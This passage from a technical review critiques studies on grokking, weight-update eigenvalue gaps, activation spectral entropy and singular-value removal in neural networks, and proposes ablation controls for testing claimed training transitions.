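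The gap also depends on the length of the updates. The eigenvalues scale with the square of that length, so updates only 6.3 times shorter would shrink the gap 40-fold, even if their split among directions stayed the same. A sudden drop in gradient size temporarily shortens Adam's updates, and at Xu's settings they would take a couple of hundred steps to recover. Gradients may well fall when a network groks, so the decline in the gap could be a consequence of grokking. Dividing the gap by the sum of all 20 eigenvalues would remove the effect of update length.

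A shrinking gap between the second and third eigenvalues means that they are moving closer together, but Xu interprets it as a sign that the top two directions are separating from the rest.

A gap between the second and third eigenvalues can also appear without learning, because momentum makes neighboring Adam updates similar. For 20 updates made from independent noise at β₁ = 0.9, the three largest eigenvalues account for about 56%, 20% and 8% of the total. Noise of constant strength would keep this gap roughly constant, so it would not explain the decline. A noise-only run that followed the real run's changing gradients would be a better test.

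Xu did not compare the gap with noise-only, replicate or shuffled-label runs, so the study does not show how much of the gap comes from Adam's handling of noise, whether the decline would recur in the same direction with a different minibatch order, or whether memorizing random labels could cause it.

Xu checked what the leading update directions do by moving the weights slightly along each one. The resulting change in the network's internal activity was larger for some inputs than for others. For modular addition, a single frequency accounted for up to 40% of this variation, compared with 2% if the variation were spread evenly across frequencies. The 40% is less striking given that two directions below the gap reached 12% and 18%. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated on a single frequency than those below the gap.

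The conclusion of another of Xu's checks depends on the choice of null. Xu used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many candidate features, to test whether different leading update directions affected the same features. The overlap was 0.25 to 0.60, far above the 0.02 expected if each direction affected a random set of features. But random directions in weight space had average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83, so the result was not specific to the leading updates, and Xu reports it as a negative finding.

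### Thresholds and interventions for spectral entropy

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for a transition in the network's activity instead of its weights. They recorded the activity just before the output layer for 512 examples and computed the entropy of its covariance eigenvalues, scaled from 0 (all the variation in one direction) to 1 (equal variation in every direction). In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 when the network grokked.

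The paper states that all ten runs crossed 0.609 before grokking. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy was falling, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold. The figure of ten out of ten comes from a different criterion, an entropy drop of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This drop occurred an average of 1,020 steps before grokking. To test a threshold, researchers need to set it on one group of runs and apply it to another.

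The threshold also depends on the task and architecture. For a task that combines permutations, the average entropy at grokking was 0.655, and the early drop was detectable in only five of ten runs. In a fully connected network trained on modular addition, the entropy fell to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is not sufficient for grokking.

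A fitted formula predicts the remaining time until grokking from the entropy. Its average error on held-out runs was 3.2% at the last check before grokking. Entropy was measured every 200 steps and grokking came at step 14,360 on average, so predicting immediate grokking at that check would have been wrong by about 1.4%. The formula is more useful earlier in training, where entropy explained about half of the variation in remaining time and the weight norm explained only 7%.

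To test whether falling entropy causes grokking, they mixed 10% of another example's activity into each example's activity during training. All ten networks still grokked, but at step 19,420 on average instead of 14,360 (p = 0.044 in a one-sided test). They then combined the mixing with rescaling that kept the weight norm the same as in normal training, and 28 of 30 networks grokked, at step 22,664 on average. They conclude that falling entropy, not the growth of the weights, mainly drives generalization.

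The intervention does not isolate entropy. If the mixed examples are unrelated, mixing changes the covariance from Σ to

0.9²Σ + 0.1²Σ = 0.82Σ.

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the scaled entropy stays the same. Any effect on entropy must come through changes in training. Mixing also requires the network to produce the right answer from contaminated activity, which could slow learning whether or not the entropy changes. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on gradients and the optimizer.

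According to a figure caption, mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, the networks grokked without crossing it, which means crossing it is not necessary for grokking either. No group received rescaling without mixing, so the extra delay could come from the rescaling. A stronger experiment would penalize low entropy directly and compare the result with that of an equally disruptive change that lets the entropy fall.

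### Removing singular components

The last step of the test is to check whether the network uses the part of the weights that changed. Thamm and colleagues treated random-matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis", so departures from it suggest learned information. They also warned that agreement with it does not show that a network learned nothing. For example, a network that perfectly copies another network with random weights will have random-looking weights too.

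Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measured the effect on training accuracy. In one layer of an image classifier trained on correct labels, they could remove about 90% of the values before accuracy fell sharply. When the network was trained on random labels, the limit was about 30%. The network had stored much of what it memorized in intermediate singular values, even though their vectors looked random.

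In networks trained with 40% wrong labels, removing about 90% of the values improved test accuracy by up to 2.5%. The improvement disappeared in networks trained much longer. Staats and colleagues suspect that the rule and the memorized labels had mixed across the spectrum in those networks.

*Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) also describes removing singular values below a Marchenko–Pastur threshold without reducing accuracy. The exact threshold may matter little. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the noise level in a small image classifier. One kept 138 singular values in a large layer and the other kept 117, but with every layer truncated, both versions were 76.3% accurate.

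Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided the singular values of a Pythia transformer language model into tenths and removed one tenth at a time from all matrices of a given type. Removing the tenth with the largest values did the most damage. In the feed-forward matrices, however, removing the tenth with the smallest values did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths.

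*Small Singular Values Matter* also describes fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference, but removing the smallest tenth afterwards sharply lowered accuracy. The published version reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. Using a null model to test only for large outliers would miss such changes.

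A further experiment by Staats and colleagues shows why a drop in accuracy can mislead. They froze the first two layers of an image classifier at their random initial values and trained the rest, which reached 46% accuracy. When they removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in the frozen layers, accuracy fell to chance. A fully trained network kept about 50% accuracy after the same treatment. The frozen layers had learned nothing, so accuracy fell because the later layers had been trained to use their outputs. Removing part of a weight matrix therefore tests whether the network uses that part, not whether training created it.

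It is better to test a claimed transition by removing components of the update accumulated over the chosen window. Subtracting one of these components from the current weights undoes only that part of the recent change. In the earlier example of a 1,000 × 1,000 update with an outlier of 0.52 and noise of standard deviation 0.003, the outlier accounts for about 3% of the update's squared norm, the same share as about 30 average bulk components combined.

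| Removed from the update | Share of squared length | Expected if the outlier carries the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The outlier | 3% | The new skill disappears and older skills remain |
| About 30 random bulk components | 3% | Little change |
| The whole bulk | 97% | The new skill mostly remains |

Removing an outlier made of noise can disturb the layer's outputs more than removing random components of equal norm, if the outlier lies along a direction in which the layer's inputs are especially large. A stricter control keeps the outlier's strength σ and input direction v but replaces its output direction u with a random one. For any input x, subtracting either version changes the layer's output by a vector of the same length, σ|v · x|. If removing the real outlier harms the new skill more than removing any of 99 random versions does, the p-value for its output direction is 0.01.

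The researcher can also add the outlier alone to the weights from before the window. If the new skill appears, the outlier is enough to produce it. If it does not appear, the result is less informative, because other layers also changed during the window and the skill may depend on those changes. Adding the outliers from all the matrices at once partly addresses this problem.

Each of these checks should measure accuracy on both training and held-out examples. If removing the bulk lowers accuracy only on the training examples, the bulk probably holds memorized answers, as it did in the networks with shuffled labels.
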